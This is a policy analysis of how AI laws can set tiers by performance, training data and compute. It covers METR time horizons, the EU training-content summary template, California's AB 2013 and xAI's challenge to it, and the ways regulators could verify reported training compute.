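Any performance threshold needs tests that are hard enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, however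 long the model itself takes.

This unit is much easier to understand than a point on an index, and the two are related. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, a typical year of frontier progress (0.55 units of capability) multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

The estimates are uncertain, though. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If the law set a threshold of eight hours, METR's best estimate would put the model below it, but the model could plausibly belong above it. Lawmakers would also have to choose a success rate. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always much shorter and is a better guide to how much work a user could hand over without checking it.

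The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. When a model completes nearly all of them, researchers have few failures from which to estimate its limit. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because timing three specialists on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and a reliable curve needs many such tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on unsolved problems. Their solutions can't have leaked into the training data, but nobody knows how long they would take a person.

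The shortage is more serious for the EU's relative test than for a fixed threshold. A regulator checking models against a fixed level can keep using a test that separates models around that level, even after the leading models score 100 per cent. But to find out which models match the leading ones, it always has to measure at the top, where the tests are weakest.

### How the candidates compare

The table judges each measure on four tests. "Comparable" means that the same figure from two developers would mean the same thing.

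| Measure | Known before release? | Comparable between developers? | Hard to game? | Related to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly, before training | Yes, if they follow the same counting rules | Fairly | Weakly |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, by the end of pretraining | Not yet | No | Weakly, and it misses reinforcement learning |
| Combined capability index | Yes, after post-training | Mostly, with the same tests and settings | Fairly, for skills that customers want | Indirectly |
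| Time horizon | Yes, but testing is slow | Mostly, if one organisation runs the tests | Fairly | More closely for AI research and unsupervised work |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes, after post-training | Rarely | No, if the developer tests itself | Most directly |

A tier that depended on performance scores at release would miss months of internal use. Anthropic, for example, had internal models in August and September 2026 that it still hadn't released in early December. A performance test would therefore have to apply when a developer finishes a model or first uses it for substantial work.

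An index is less closely linked to harm than its breadth suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in these areas is directly relevant to cyberattacks but is a poorer guide to whether a model can persuade people or help with laboratory work.

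Tests of dangerous abilities measure something much closer to what lawmakers fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes exercises in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the two groups' success rates are compared. These exercises are slow and need many participants. If four of 40 novices succeeded without the model and ten of 40 with it, the difference could still be due to chance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has argued that capability evaluations aren't on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

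None of these measures is good enough to replace compute by itself, but a combined index would be a useful second way for a model to qualify for the upper tier. A fixed threshold of 155 on Epoch AI's scale would have covered GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 with some room to spare, regardless of how much compute their developers used. That would help to cover the efficient Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP. Tests of dangerous abilities could then determine which safeguards a model in the tier needs. Lawmakers would have to specify the benchmarks, the settings and who runs the tests, and fix the version of the index for a set period so that a recalculation by Epoch AI couldn't move a model into another tier.

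## What must developers disclose about training data?

Rules on training data cover far more developers than rules on compute or performance. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training content, regardless of the model's tier or whether it is open-source. In California, AB 2013 applies to almost any generative AI system that the public can use. Both laws require developers to publish the information rather than report it to a regulator.

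The EU AI Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) interprets this as comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The Commission mainly wanted to help copyright holders enforce their rights. It also hoped the summary would help people find out about uses of their personal data, businesses judge how diverse the data was, and researchers study a model's limitations, though a single form is unlikely to meet all these needs.

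### The EU summary, field by field

Providers must use the Commission's template, which has three parts and covers every stage of training. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any earlier model it modified, and gives the languages and the latest date of the data. It then picks a size band for each type of content.

| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
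|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide. If a dense model has 400 billion parameters and its text falls in the middle band, the design formula puts its training compute anywhere from 2.4 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a reader still can't work out its tier.

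The second part covers the sources. The provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset it used. A public dataset is a collection that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. It is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could describe a collection of 290 billion tokens in general terms without naming it.

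Providers can give much less detail about licensed data. They must state whether they have commercial licences from rights holders and for which types of content, but they don't have to name the rights holders. They must name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if the datasets are publicly known.

The provider must also state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, including email and social media, and describe those products. For synthetic data, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data. It can describe unreleased models in more general terms, but must include their training data if rights holders may need to know about it. Otherwise, a developer could train a private model on pirated books, use that model's output to train a second one, and disclose only that the second model was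 trained on synthetic text. A final field covers all other data, such as scanned documents and examples written by hired specialists.

The third part concerns copyright and illegal content. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Providers describe how they respect opt-outs, for instance by obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may collect. They also describe in general terms how they remove material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content.

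Material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question is outside the mandatory fields, unless the model learns from it.

### Which websites must a developer name?

When a provider collects web pages itself, it must name its crawlers (the programs that do the collecting), explain how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, and give the collection period. It must also list the 10 per cent of internet domains from which it took the most content. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

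For a publisher, this is the most useful field in the template, but it has large gaps. A developer that scraped 2 million domains would list only 200,000. The ranking depends on volume, so a site with a few hundred fine poems will probably be left out, while a site with millions of product reviews is included. An individual blogger also learns very little from an entry for a large blogging platform.

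The list of domains leaves out anything the developer obtained through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because a third party did the crawling. A developer that relied entirely on Common Crawl could name that one source and list no domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

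### Deadlines for new and old models

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but must state and justify each gap.

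According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains its model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act against missing or inadequate summaries, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether the provider has completed the template properly, not whether a particular book or photograph was in the data.

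### California's twelve items

AB 2013, now section 3111 of California's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post documentation about the training data on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, whether free or paid. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and gives no extra time for those released before it took effect.

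The law has no threshold for compute, revenue or company size. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may cover companies that build their own systems or materially modify another company's model, as well as well-known developers. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

| Item in AB 2013 | Closest part of the EU template |
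|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and the most-scraped domains, but not of licensors |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | None, apart from the purpose of the crawlers |
| Number of data points, in general ranges | Three size bands for each type of content |
| Types of data points, or of labels | General description of the content |
| Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection, or all of it is in the public domain | No such question, but a description of how the provider respects opt-outs |
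| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Yes or no for licences, with the types of content |
| Whether the data includes personal information | No general question, but a section on user data |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Only respect for opt-outs and removal of illegal content |
| Collection period, and whether collection continues | Crawling period and latest date of the data |
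| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the models that generated it |

The EU template requires much more detail about where the data came from. California's law requires developers to answer more direct questions about what the data contains, including whether any of it is under copyright. For a large language model the answer is almost certainly yes, so that disclosure will rarely be informative.

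### One invented model under both laws

Suppose a large company called Harbour trains a language model on 12 trillion tokens of text and sells it in Europe and California. The table shows what it would have to disclose if it completed both documents conscientiously.

| What Harbour did | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Used 12 trillion tokens in total | "More than 10 trillion" | A range, such as "trillions of tokens" |
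| Took 8 trillion from Common Crawl | Name and link | The source, perhaps only as "public web data" |
| Took 200 billion from a public collection of novels | A general description | The source, perhaps only as "public datasets" |
| Scraped 3 trillion from 2 million domains | Crawler, dates and 200,000 domains | The source in general terms, with dates |
| Licensed 300 billion from a news agency | That it has a licence for text | That it has a licence, and possibly the agency's name |
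| Used 100 billion from customers' chats | That it did so, and through which product | The source, and that the data includes personal information |
| Generated 400 billion with an unreleased model | That it did so, with a description of the model | That it used synthetic data |

Suppose three people want to know whether Harbour used their work. A newspaper publisher whose site ranked 5,000th by volume would find its domain in the EU list, unless Harbour were a small company, in which case the list would stop at 1,000. A poet whose site ranked 1,200,000th would find nothing in either document. A novelist could learn that the data included a collection of fiction, but not which one, because the collection makes up only 2.4 per cent of Harbour's public text.

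California's law could require Harbour to name the news agency, because it covers "sources or owners", whereas the EU template expressly lets developers leave licensed sources unnamed. But California's law requires only a "high-level summary", and Harbour could argue that "licensed news archives" is enough. Neither the California disclosure nor the EU one would show how much of the training text came from each source.

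### How good were the first summaries?

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a data document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a summary under the Act.

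The researchers split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and, separately, its contact details. A document earned one point, half a point or none on each check, and important fields counted for more. The researchers combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension into a usefulness score. One person graded each document and another verified the result.

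| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply. SpeakLeash lost points because it referred readers to research papers for its list of public datasets. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered one yes-or-no question about its data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information, and it gave no details of user data.

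The scores show that a small organisation can complete the template well, but they provide little evidence about its hardest field, scraped data. Bria trained only on licensed data, which needs hardly any disclosure. Apertus and SmolLM3 got full marks for scraped data, probably because most of the checks didn't apply to developers who reported no crawling of their own. The graders worked from the documents, not the training data, so they could notice contradictions but not missing sources. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested their scoring with rights holders or regulators. Mozilla funded the study and employs one of the three researchers.

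### What the largest developers published

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google launched Gemini 3 that November, after the duty had begun. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies published only brief descriptions of the data in their model cards. They published proper summaries just before the AI Office could impose fines. The first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

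OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on time, one day before the model went on the EU market. It gives some substantive information, including that all four types of data are in the highest size band and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the synthetic data. It also states that OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, unless they opt out.

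Elsewhere the summary gives little detail. OpenAI names a single large public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which of the archive's many snapshots it used. It also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video but names none of them. Unless OpenAI used at least 34 datasets of a given type, at least one of them must exceed the 3 per cent mark. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets, but it seems more likely that the field is incomplete. To the yes-or-no question about commercial licences, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote about "broad partnerships".

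In the template's field for domain names, OpenAI lists categories of website, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Google does much the same for Gemma 4, naming the educational, government, legal and research sectors. These answers are hard to reconcile with the template's sample entry, "example.com".

The problem seems to be general. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had assessed 39 summaries by the time enforcement began and counted 20 more as missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers. The group has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The approaching fines evidently persuaded developers to publish summaries,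 but not to complete the field that publishers most need.

Californian disclosures are even less detailed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and doesn't name a single dataset. It mentions "data that may be protected by copyright" without confirming that any of it is. It also says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the company's EU summary gives a crawling period that begins in March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to material that others collected, but neither document explains the difference.

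PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as similarly broad. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) at least follows the law's list of required disclosures item by item, but describes its sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the style of Anthropic's document that Claude wrote it, and that the industry isn't taking the law seriously.

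### Would more detail give away trade secrets?

Developers object that their choice of data is one of the main things that sets their models apart. Competitors can buy the same chips and read the same research papers, but they don't know which sources a rival chose, how it filtered them or in what proportions it mixed them. Full disclosure would save competitors many expensive experiments.

The Commission's template requires different levels of detail for different sources. Providers give the most detail on public datasets, which competitors can download anyway, and the least on licensed ones. They don't have to disclose how much of their data comes from each source, and the size bands are too wide for anyone to work it out. The Commission's reason for asking for less about licensed data is that the rights holders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning holds for a publisher that signed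 a licence, but not for a freelance journalist whose articles the publisher included without telling her.

The list of domains is the hardest case. Competitors would learn which sites a developer found worth keeping, and publishers would learn whom to sue, but only the first is a trade-secret concern. Website owners can already see from their server logs whether a declared crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot has visited, but not whether their pages survived the filtering. The template doesn't require volumes, and a competitor could probably learn little about the training method from an alphabetical list without them. On balance, the trade-secret objection is a much stronger reason to withhold the data mix and the filters than to replace 200,000 domain names with a sentence about sectors.

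### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its words, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, AB 2013 is a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap.

xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. PPC Land reports that xAI also asked in January 2026 for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued.

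The First Amendment claim depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it, and few laws survive that test. Courts are more lenient with rules on commercial speech, and more lenient still when a company must disclose only plain, uncontroversial facts about its products.

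Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's training data transparency law on 4 March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. On trade secrets, he found that xAI had made broad claims about the value of training data without identifying specific harm from the disclosures, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

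Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood (quoted in MLex, 2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by 28 November. Developers must still comply with the law in the meantime, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal concerns only the temporary relief, so the constitutional claims will remain open whichever side wins.

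The statements that developers have published are a problem for both sides. If a few vague paragraphs satisfy the law, it is hard to see which trade secret xAI would lose. California defends the law as a way to help consumers choose between Grok and ChatGPT, but paragraphs that vague hardly help them do so. AI researchers supporting the state make a better case for detailed disclosure. In a court brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that undisclosed data can conceal test questions, personal information and illegal material.

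SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. AB 2013 has no such provision, which makes it more exposed to xAI's property claim. LawAI describes redaction provisions in other laws as a safety valve. xAI's free-speech claim could affect more laws, because a ruling that disclosure rules must pass strict scrutiny might also threaten laws on safety reporting. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about this.

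### Can a publisher prove that a developer used its articles?

The EU's summaries are meant to help rights holders enforce their rights, and a case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why they need that help. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google in Budapest. It claims that Google trained the Gemini models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers.

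On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions on training in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. He wrote in a heading of his opinion that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google used the articles to train the models (Szpunar, 2026). He also argued that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026).

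Szpunar still discussed training in case the Court disagreed with him, and thought it involves copying protected works. Publishers would then still have to prove that a developer copied their works, and deal with the exception for text and data mining.

A training-content summary wouldn't have provided the proof in this case. The Gemini models of 2023 and 2024 were on the market before August 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to publish summaries for them. If those summaries resemble the one for Gemma 4, they will list sectors rather than websites. Even a complete list might leave out a small Hungarian news site. Its absence would prove nothing, because the site could be among the other 90 per cent or inside Common Crawl.

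If the domain did appear, the publisher would have much stronger evidence, because the list covers domains whose content the provider used for training, not every site its crawler visited. Google would in effect be admitting that it had trained on something from the site. The entry wouldn't identify the articles, but a court might order further disclosure because of it. An author whose novel is on somebody else's website would gain much less, and might have to rely on technical tests of whether the model has memorised the text.

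Like Company fared better on the chatbot's answers. When Gemini looks up a current news story and summarises it, anyone can save the answer and compare it with the original. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), Szpunar concluded that such answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, for example when they systematically reproduce so much of an article's recognisable wording that readers have no need to visit the site. But the template's mandatory fields leave out this kind of use, since the model retrieves the article without being trained on it. The training-data summaries would therefore not help publishers with the claim that Szpunar considers viable.

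For now, a training data summary is more useful for deciding whom to question than for winning a case. The Commission refers rights holders who need more than the summary provides to mediation and the courts.

### Why does data so rarely set a tier?

Lawmakers could in principle place a model in a higher tier because of its training data. Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider the quality or size of the dataset when it designates a model. Dataset size alone is a poor guide to capability. The 600-million-parameter model among the Commission's compute examples was trained on more than twice as much text as the dense 400-billion-parameter one, but its training took less than 0.5% of the compute, and it would almost certainly be far less capable.

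The size of a dataset also doesn't reflect its quality, which has no standard measure. A trillion tokens of textbooks and a trillion tokens of spam count as the same size, and developers can change a token count by repeating data or splitting text into tokens differently.

Biden's executive order used training data to set a tier in one narrow case, with a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because the kind of data indicated the kind of danger. A regulator could do the same for other hazardous subjects. But to decide whether a model was trained "mainly" on such data, it would need to know what share of the data came from each source, and neither the EU summary nor California's documentation includes that.

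## How can a regulator check what it is told?

Compute thresholds have so far relied on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total was accurate, or that a developer had reported every training run it should have.

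An official checking a reported figure knows which model to ask about and can compare the developer's number with other evidence. Finding an unreported training run is harder, because the evidence has to come from someone other than the developer. Compute is the most promising of the three quantities for both tasks, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, while test scores and training data leave far fewer physical traces. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

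### Logs and invoices

The simplest check is to ask for the records behind the figure. A company with thousands of chips normally keeps track of which jobs ran on them and for how long, and the chip-based formula converts those hours into operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak does

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, just below the EU threshold. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, the run should have taken about 6.25 million chip-hours. If the logs show 25 million, the developer would need to explain the difference. It may have used the other hours on failed experiments, which the European Commission doesn't count. Or the chips may have run at only 10 per cent of their peak, though that would be well below the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent.

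Invoices are a useful second source because another company issues them. Financial filings are better, since investors can sue over false statements. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

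A company-wide bill is much less helpful for deciding which tier a model belongs in. At Olmo 3's prices and efficiency, $8.9 billion would pay for about 45 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP. To check one model, an auditor has to see the records for that model.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. This access let the outside team tell the public, with confidence, that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the company's recent acceleration.

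METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, though METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A regulator that lets auditors see confidential compute figures would do well to insist that they have the same right.

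### Cloud companies, power meters and site visits

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company already has most of the evidence. It records the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected, and their power and network use, in order to bill customers and run its machines. Ansari rates these records as usable now. A cloud company could also warn the regulator when a customer approaches a threshold. For example, a warning set at half of a 10^26 FLOP threshold would be triggered at about 35 million H100-hours, assuming 40 per cent efficiency.

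Chip-hours alone don't distinguish training from other work. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But if 50 of a cloud company's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it would find 47 or 48 of the training runs and wrongly flag about as many other jobs. A flag could help an official decide which customers to question, but it wouldn't be enough to justify a fine.

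Many leading developers own their clusters, which leaves a larger gap because no separate cloud company holds the records. Officials would have to rely more on electricity meters and inspections, which Ansari also considers usable now. With cooling, an H100 needs roughly a kilowatt, so the 65-day run on 16,000 chips would draw about 16 megawatts. A meter would detect a load that large, but it couldn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

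Inspectors can count the chips at a site and compare the total with purchase records. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff and shows only what was there on the day of the inspection. The most demanding audits in the literature add short-notice visits, laboratory tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, but their proponents don't think anyone can carry them out yet.

### What can outsiders estimate?

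Researchers can estimate how much compute a company uses without any access to the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the compute a developer uses can differ a lot from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was equivalent to 2 to 3 million. Even 2 million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours if they all worked on one run at 40 per cent of their peak. A regulator can use an estimate like this to confirm that a company has enough compute to cross a threshold, but not that any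 particular model crossed it.

To estimate a model's training compute from a company's supply of chips, an outsider has to guess how many of the chips were used to train it, for how long and how efficiently. Kaplan has said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that these guesses can be badly wrong even for one of the most closely watched developers.

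Outsiders also miss some of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites visible in public sources. It attributes about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

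Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Satellite images are therefore better suited to enforcing the American threshold, and they will become less useful if lawmakers lower the thresholds to keep up with more efficient training.

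### Measuring on the chip

A meter on the chip would remove most of the guesswork. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but its designers built them to find faults, not to produce evidence. Ansari thinks a regulator could adapt them where companies cooperate.

Engineers have proposed sturdier meters. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add less than 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors, so space isn't the obstacle. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip.

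Neither design is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work started today, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 46,000 in six years. A regulator could then measure compute accurately, but compute might no longer distinguish the models it cares about.

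Some AI chips also have a secure area that can sign a statement about the work done inside it. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without showing anyone the model. According to Ansari, existing versions suit tasks on a single chip, but frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips together.

| Check on compute | Usable now? | What it can confirm | Main gap |
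|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs and invoices | Yes | The chip-hours behind a declared figure | The developer keeps the logs |
| Cloud companies' records | Yes | The chip-hours a customer rented | They leave out chips the developer owns |
| Power meters and site visits | Yes | The size of a facility | They rarely identify the work |
| Outside estimates | Yes, roughly | A company's total compute | They can't single out one model reliably |
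| Meters on the chip | No | The operations themselves | Years of development and replacement |

Ansari also argues that chip meters don't have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector can find, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

### An audited account of all the compute

A training compute total describes one model, but many recent worries concern what a company does with all its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and have an outside auditor check the figures. The proposal is mainly meant to let a company prove that it is slowing down, but the method would also suit an ordinary disclosure rule.

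First, the company logs every job. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the responsible user or account. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer use, it includes the model, the number of tokens, whether the exchange is later used for training, and the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

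Then the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to each use. For example, a company might use 100,000 hours on H100s to serve customers and 50,000 hours on newer chips for research. Research takes 50 per cent of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 56 per cent if it counts as two and a half. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

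Classifying the jobs is harder. People and AI systems sort them by whether they are "capabilities" work, which helps make models more able. This includes training a stronger model, experimenting on algorithms and generating training data. Work that improves both safety and ability also counts.

It is often unclear whether a job counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They would rather exempt some safety research and product development, so that a company whose capabilities work is limited can still use its chips productively. In doubtful cases they prefer to count a job as capabilities work, but they don't worry much about jobs that use little compute.

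The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with two invented disclosures, one from a company working at full speed and one from a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | About 1% |
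| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Because exchanges used in training help improve models, the total for capabilities is 66 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

The company would also publish its method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classified as not contributing to capabilities. It would pick these at random, giving more weight to projects that used more compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged elsewhere, the chance of at least one such project appearing among the 30 would be

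1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

If only a fiftieth of it did, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. The reader would still have to recognise the project from its description.

The audit comes last. Dean and Larsen accept that people inside a company could manipulate the figures, and they don't consider a basic audit reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent. With an error that size, a regulator could still tell the two invented companies apart but would find it difficult to enforce a strict 15 per cent limit.

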